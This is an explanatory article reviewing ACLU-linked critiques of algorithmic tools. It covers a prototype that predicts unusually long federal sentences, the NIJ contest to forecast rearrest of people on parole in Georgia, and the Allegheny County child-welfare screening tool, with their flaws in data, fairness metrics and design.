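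The rule was designed to flag 10 percent of sentences, but it flagged about 6 percent. Meyer and colleagues explain that the model slightly overestimates the spread, which puts the cutoff too high. If the bell curve were exactly right, a rate of 6 percent would mean the estimated spread was about a fifth too large. For the invented defendant, a true spread of 12.5 months would lower the cutoff from 79 months to 76. The model otherwise fits well, with the legal facts accounting for about 89 percent of the variation in sentence length in the test data.

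### Stage two: who is at risk?

The risk score comes from a separate model, which predicts the flag without any information about the offence. It uses facts that should make no difference, including the defendant's race, sex and education, the court's location, the judge's race and sex, and the party of the president who appointed the judge. It gives each fact a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. The fitting method, LASSO, sets the weights of unhelpful facts to zero.

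In the published weights, the most unfavourable court district multiplies the odds of an especially lengthy sentence by about 2.3. One racial category, unnamed in the table, multiplies them by about 1.2. The judge's appointing party has almost no effect by itself but matters somewhat in combination with the region. The judge's race and sex have no weight.

If the hypothetical defendant started with a 6 percent risk, being sentenced in that district would raise it to about 13 percent, and also belonging to that racial category would raise it to about 15 percent. The defendant's lawyer could learn this in time to prepare for the hearing.

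These weights do not measure discrimination. LASSO shrinks them, and facts that tend to occur together can share or hide each other's effects. One of the largest weights, which also more than doubles the odds, is for an indicator of the charging document's status in the records. It is hard to see why this would make a judge harsher, so part of the score may reflect differences in record-keeping.

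### How accurate is it?

The tool had an AUC of 0.64 on the test data, which means it would rate a randomly chosen person with an especially lengthy sentence as higher risk than a randomly chosen person without one 64 percent of the time. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

Under a published standard for criminal justice tools, an AUC from 0.64 to 0.70 is "good", so the tool barely qualifies. COMPAS and the PSA fall in the same band. However, Bao and colleagues mention that people in the field consider a model reasonable to deploy if its AUC is above 0.65, and the tool falls just short of that. Flagging the top 25 percent instead of the top 10 gives an AUC of 0.63, so the result hardly depends on the cutoff.

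Meyer and colleagues also divided people into five equal groups by predicted risk. Those in the highest group were about four times as likely to get an especially lengthy sentence as those in the lowest, and about twice as likely as the average person. Since the average was 6 percent, roughly 88 of every 100 people in the highest group did not get such a sentence. The PSA performed similarly in Kentucky, where people in its top two groups missed court at only twice the average rate.

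### Missing facts and arbitrary lines

The hardest problem is that the sentence-length model omits some of what a judge may properly consider. The team left out some legally relevant facts because too many records lacked them. The data also do not cover plea negotiations, which settle more than 90 percent of federal cases, or what a judge learned at trial. If defendants in one district tend to have committed worse offences in ways the data do not show, the tool will wrongly attribute their longer sentences to the district.

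The model can also miss real disparities. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that after a change in sentencing rules, prosecutors recorded more drug weights just above the threshold for harsher treatment, especially for Black and Hispanic defendants. Because the model treats those weights as legitimate facts, it would classify the resulting long sentences as normal.

The dataset is also incomplete. Its creators lost about 50,000 sentences just by trying to add judges' initials, and some court districts are missing. Federal judges sentenced 67,742 people in 2016, more than the dataset contains for 2016 and 2017 together.

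Calling the top 10 percent "especially lengthy" is a policy choice, which Meyer and colleagues describe as arbitrary. It also takes current American practice as the norm. If every judge gave 20 years for a minor offence, the model would flag none of those sentences. In a 2022 article for the ACLU, *What if Algorithms Worked For Accused People, Instead of Against Them?*, Horowitz, Lum and colleagues point out that Norway caps most sentences at 21 years. They compare their choice of thresholds to the Bureau of Prisons' decision during the pandemic to change the thresholds on its own tool, which reduced the number of medically vulnerable people eligible for release.

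### A tool and an argument

One of the authors' two purposes was to help defendants. A public defender could use the scores when negotiating a plea or preparing for sentencing. A prisoner could use the sentence-length model to support a request for a shorter sentence under the First Step Act of 2018. A president could use it to find candidates for clemency, including people convicted of violent crimes, whom clemency campaigns usually leave out.

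The other purpose was to challenge the tools that courts already use. Meyer and colleagues expected critics to object to missing data, doubtful definitions and subjective choices, and asked them to apply the same objections to tools that score defendants.

This is a good argument, but the two cases differ in important ways. A defender of COMPAS could say that rearrest, though a flawed measure, is a recorded event, while an "especially lengthy" sentence is only the output of another model. Meyer and colleagues concede that ordinary risk tools don't have this problem. But more mistakes are tolerable in their tool, because a false alarm might mean extra preparation for a lawyer or an unnecessary sentence review by a judge, while a false alarm from a pretrial tool can put someone in jail.

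Horowitz was cautious about the first purpose, saying in Government Technology's *Criminal Justice Algorithm Predicts Risk of Biased Sentencing* that "we're not so sure that this algorithm will or should be used" and adding that "we're critics of a lot of these algorithms". The tool was still a prototype, and judges might resist being told they were likely to be biased. Horowitz was more positive about the sentence-length model, because public defenders find it hard to work out how courts have sentenced comparable people.

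Horowitz, Lum and colleagues sounded more hopeful in *Algorithms Have Potential To Reduce Sentencing Disparities* (September 2022). They wrote that such a tool could greatly reduce racial disparities in clemency, but called their own "undemocratic" because four people had chosen its variables without a public process. The article describes Horowitz as the ACLU's head of analytics, as did the one in June, which makes it more likely that Horowitz ran the department for a time after Lucia Tian.

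Horowitz told Government Technology that talks were starting with public defence workers to find out whether the models would help them or they needed something else. There are no known reports of a defender, court or clemency office using either model since. Anyone wanting to use them now would first have to retrain them, because the sentences in their training data are about ten years old.

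## Two government prediction projects examined: parole in Georgia and child welfare in Allegheny County

Horowitz also helped examine two prediction projects that government agencies had set up, unlike the sentencing tool, which was the authors' own prototype. One was a contest to predict which people on parole in Georgia would be rearrested. The other is a tool that Allegheny County uses when deciding which families to investigate for child neglect.

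### The Georgia contest

In April 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) offered $723,000 in prizes for the best forecasts of recidivism. It released records on 25,835 people who left Georgia prisons on parole between 2013 and 2015. Contestants estimated each person's chance of arrest for any new felony or misdemeanour in the first, second and third years after release. More than 70 teams entered, according to the NIJ.

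*Challenge Accepted?* (2023) concluded that the contest had serious flaws and perhaps should not have taken place. Tobi Jegede, Gerchick and Horowitz worked at the ACLU, and their co-author Amreeta Mathai worked at its New York affiliate.

They first objected to using arrest as the outcome. Arrest is a poor proxy for crime in Georgia for the same reasons as in the COMPAS data. The contest also treated all arrests the same, whether for accidentally walking onto private property or for a violent assault.

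The records also included the risk score and supervision level that Georgia gave each person at release. Jegede and colleagues learned through a public records request that the score came from another tool that predicted arrest. People with high supervision levels see their parole officers more often, so officers have more chances to catch them doing something wrong. A model trained on these records could treat the effect of close supervision as a fact about the person.

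The winning models do not seem to have relied heavily on the old risk score. In an NIJ publication, *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, White, Rief and colleagues (2025) counted how often winners listed each variable among their five most important. The score was in the top five in four of ten first-year reports, one of eight second-year reports and none of the eleven third-year reports. But the frequency of drug tests, which also depends partly on how closely officers supervise someone, was important in the later rounds.

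### Clues from the future

The drug tests point to a worse problem, data leakage, where a model's inputs contain clues about the outcome that nobody would have when making a real forecast. Suppose everyone on parole takes a drug test each month. If police rearrest one man after four months, he has four tests on record, while a man who stays out of trouble for three years has 36. A model can use those totals to identify the man who was rearrested. It would do well in a contest but would be no use to a parole officer, who needs the forecast before the tests have happened.

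A winning team from the software company SAS believed that something like this had happened. It found patterns in the employment and drug-test variables that revealed many of the rearrests, and suspected that the figures described people as of about 2020 instead of at release. Another winner, Team TrueFit, thought that extra decimal places in some variables might have helped models predict when a rearrest occurred.

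Contestants did not have the employment and drug-test data in the first round, so this leak cannot explain the first-year results, but it could matter a great deal in the later rounds. The share of days employed and the number of jobs per year were each among the top five variables in seven of the eight second-year reports that White and colleagues counted. White and colleagues suggest that case managers could learn from such patterns, but if SAS was right, some may be accidents of how officials compiled the data.

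SAS wrote that it would "discourage the use of any submitted models in live environments". Six of the other 25 winning papers also questioned how reliable or useful the results were, according to Jegede and colleagues.

### A fairness score that rewarded flagging nobody

NIJ measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so a lower score was better. When a team gave someone a 60 percent chance of rearrest, the squared error was 0.16 (0.4 squared) if police rearrested that person and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if they did not.

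Some prizes also took race into account. For these, a forecast of 0.5 or more counted as a prediction of rearrest, and the judges compared the false positive rates (FP) for Black and white people:

fairness score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FP for Black people − FP for white people|)

A higher score was better. NIJ chose false positives because wrongly rating someone as high risk can lead to excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes for people on parole. The reason is sensible, but the 0.5 cutoff undermined it.

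Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, analysed contest data on 18,028 people. Police had rearrested 5,377 of them within a year, a base rate of just under 0.3. Most people's risk was well below the 0.5 cutoff, so models flagged few of them. A contestant could eliminate the fairness penalty by lowering every forecast above the cutoff to 0.4999, because the model would then flag nobody and both false positive rates would be zero.

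This trick reduces accuracy very little. For someone whose true risk is 60 percent, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, and a forecast of 0.4999 has one of about 0.25. Mohler and Porter found that all their models had Brier scores of 0.192 or 0.193, with or without the trick. The models' fairness scores ranged from 0.787 to 0.808, and models that flagged nobody did as well as or better than more sophisticated ones.

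Even a cruder forecast that does not distinguish between any two people would beat the weakest of Mohler and Porter's models. Giving everyone the same 29.8 percent risk would produce a Brier score of about 0.209 and, with no penalty, a fairness score of 0.791.

Mohler and Porter had entered the contest. Their team capped its forecasts for women but not for men. It came first, third and second in the three fairness rounds for women and never reached the top five for men. They called such a solution "not useful in practice", because a practical tool has to identify the people who need more support. They did not oppose prediction, and Mohler was on the board of Geolitica, an analytics company that served police.

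NIJ suggested that fairness had improved along with accuracy, because the winners' penalties were smaller than average. The score cannot establish this, since a small penalty might mean that a model treated Black and white people alike, or only that it rarely predicted anyone's rearrest. Six winning papers pointed out the problem with the cutoff.

### Who had a say

Jegede and colleagues attribute these faults to NIJ's exclusion of people on parole. They found no sign that anyone on parole in Georgia had helped design the contest, could remove their own records or even knew about it. A team of engineers who admitted that they did not know the research on recidivism won $6,000. The team wrote in its paper that "the convict has the choice to come back to jail". Another team won $6,000 after spending most of its time building a software library.

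This explanation fits some of the faults better than others. People who had been on parole could have told NIJ how supervision leads to arrests, and might have asked why a trespass counted as much as an assault. They would have been less likely to notice the problem with the cutoff, which Mohler and Porter found by working through the formula. A statistician with a day to test the rules could have found it before the contest opened.

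NIJ considered the contest a success. It reported that the winning forecasts were substantially more accurate than chance or simple models based on age, race and gender, and that open data had given Georgia's parole agency access to a wider range of expertise. In 2025, however, White and colleagues found that winning scores often differed only at the fifth or sixth decimal place, which made no practical difference, and that simple models did about as well as complex ones. They advised agencies to consider simple, transparent models, and said NIJ had made a mistake by not requiring winners to discuss fairness or bias in their reports.

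Their finding about simple models is probably the contest's most useful result. It also supports the ACLU's scepticism, since it suggests that more sophisticated methods could not predict much better from the same records.

### How Allegheny County scores a family

The Georgia contest produced models that perhaps nobody should use, but Allegheny County has been using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. Its leading developers were Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, now at the University of North Carolina, according to the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*

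Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse or severe neglect. The tool applies only to less serious reports, such as those about truancy or a parent's drug use, which the county may dismiss. The call screeners who decide can look up hundreds of facts about a family in county databases. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county introduced the tool to condense these facts into one score, especially for calls where the risk is unclear.

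For each child on a report, the model estimates the probability that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The tool then ranks this probability against those for earlier reports on a scale from 1 to 20, with each score covering five percent of the earlier cases. A score of 20 means that the child's estimated risk is in the top five percent, but fewer than half of children with that score are removed.

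The screener sees one result for the family, based on the highest score of any child. If that score is 18 or more and any child is under 16, the screen shows a "high-risk" label instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it selects dismissal. In other cases the screener sees the number and decides. Supervisors can override the defaults and often do, and the investigators never see the score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

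The model predicts a decision by the authorities, so removal is a proxy for harm much as arrest is for crime. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, blurs this distinction by describing the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years".

### What the audit found

Gerchick, Jegede, Horowitz and six co-authors examined the tool in the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023). Two of the co-authors, Anjana Samant and Kath Xu, worked in the ACLU's Women's Rights Project, according to the biographies of Gerchick, Shemtov and colleagues. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2023) reported that it also contributed to the work.

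Allegheny County gave Horowitz and his co-authors records of child welfare reports from 2010 to 2014 and the weights of the model it was using in July 2021, so they could retrain the model without some variables and see what changed. They argue that the developers made policy decisions while treating them as technical ones. The developers had described one threshold for choosing variables as "rather arbitrary".

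Grouping children's scores was one such decision. The authors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 and scores of 5, 10 and 18. The child welfare report concerns the youngest, whose score is low, but the eldest child's score makes the whole family "high risk". Larger families are more likely to be labeled this way. If each child had an independent 15 percent chance of scoring 18 or more, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance of at least one such score. The real increase is smaller because siblings share much of their history.

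The authors found that Black and non-Black people were about equally likely to receive most individual scores. When the scores were combined by household, a large gap appeared, and Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children. The developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, although screeners see only the household result. When measured by household, the tool sometimes had a lower AUC and more false positives.

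The county had always required staff to assess every child on a report, and a screener who saw only the youngest child's score might miss danger to a sibling. These are reasons to use the highest score, but the county could instead show all three scores and let the screener judge.

The authors also questioned which records the tool should use. The table gives their main comparisons. They counted a household as Black if the county had recorded at least one person on the report as Black.

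| Share of households | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "high risk" under the current rules | 33% | 20% |
| Labelled "high risk", five or more people on the report | 47.4% | 30% |
| Someone has ever been in juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Someone has ever been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Someone has ever been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Leaving out all juvenile probation records lowered the model's AUC only slightly, from 0.739 to 0.737. Among families with such records, the share that the tool labelled high risk fell by more than 10 percent.

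The model included disability through three variables about past use of public mental health or addiction services. The researchers compared people whose records were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had used such services. Scores were up to three points higher when the perpetrator had used them. Three points can move a family from 15, where the screener decides, to 18, where the default is an investigation. These variables do not record treatment that a parent pays for privately. The researchers do not give an overall rate for households with disabled members. Retraining the model without these variables again changed the AUC by less than 0.01.

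Some facts permanently make a parent count as riskier, such as having spent a night in the county jail, even without a conviction, or having once been eligible for Medicaid. Families cannot change these facts, many do not know that the tool exists, and screeners cannot see which facts raised a score. Removing all of the "ever in" variables that record such facts also produced an AUC of 0.737.

The authors make a strong case that the county could have left out these records with almost no loss of accuracy, as the county measured it. But for reports with five or more people, removing the "ever in" variables narrowed the racial gap only modestly, from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. Other variables evidently carry much of the same information, so a county that wanted a much smaller gap would have to change more than the list of inputs.

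### The county's defence

The county had published rebuttals to the writer Virginia Eubanks in 2018 and the Associated Press in 2022. It did not respond when the ACLU team asked for comment in January and February 2023. The tool's designers did not reply either, according to the ACLU of Florida.

The county told Ho and Burke of the Associated Press that the disability data, when included, "is predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents may need extra support. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein deferred to the county's answers. The county's reply does not establish that the disability data improves the model's predictions, because a variable can predict removal by itself and still add almost nothing to a model with hundreds of others.

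The Justice Department had also been looking into possible discrimination against disabled families, according to WESA's *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). No public finding is known.

The county's better argument is that screeners made poor decisions without the tool. They had dismissed 27 percent of the highest-risk reports and investigated 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones, according to an older version of the department's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. The model itself probably decided which reports were high risk, which would make these figures weaker evidence of poor decisions. Evidence from after the county began using the tool is more useful.

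Rittenhouse (2026) compared reports that the AFST affected with reports it did not, and found that the tool reduced racial gaps in investigations and removals. According to the department's 2024 review, an earlier version of this research found that the gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8, and that the gap in removals among investigated reports fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. The county has called the study independent, but Vaithianathan's employer, Auckland University of Technology, hosts the paper, which suggests some connection with the tool's developers.

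Stanford researchers hired by the county also found smaller racial gaps. The department's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), reports that the gap in removals disappeared, but marks only the narrowing in cases opened for services as statistically significant. According to the department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), an earlier Stanford evaluation found no significant change in consistency between screeners, although it covered only 11 of them.

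According to the department, a similar tool halved the racial gap in investigations in a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado. *Better Together?* (2025), which appears to be a later account of the same trial, reports that the tool cut investigations of Black children by 13 percentage points but describes this estimate as imprecise.

These results conflict with the ACLU audit less than they seem to. The evaluations compare screeners who have the tool with screeners who don't, while the audit examines the tool's recommendations and how other designs would have changed them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) also describes research which found that the AFST's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. It is quite possible that screeners and the tool together treat Black families more equally than either would alone, and that a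 tool without the jail and probation records would do better still.

The county concedes that its screeners did not understand the scores. They did not know which facts the tool used, and some reran it with slightly altered information to find out. In a separate study, parents, lawyers and social workers were mostly hostile to such tools, though the county thinks many of their concerns are unjustified. It says it made community engagement a priority and held six meetings about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) points out that the outside parties named in the county's process evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The list did not include families, and Jegede and colleagues make a similar complaint about Georgia.

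The county was still using the AFST in late October 2026, according to its website, and had advised other places considering similar tools. It had moved to a newer version of the model by the time the ACLU team published its audit. The team believed the newer version kept several of the same design choices but did not have the data to test this.
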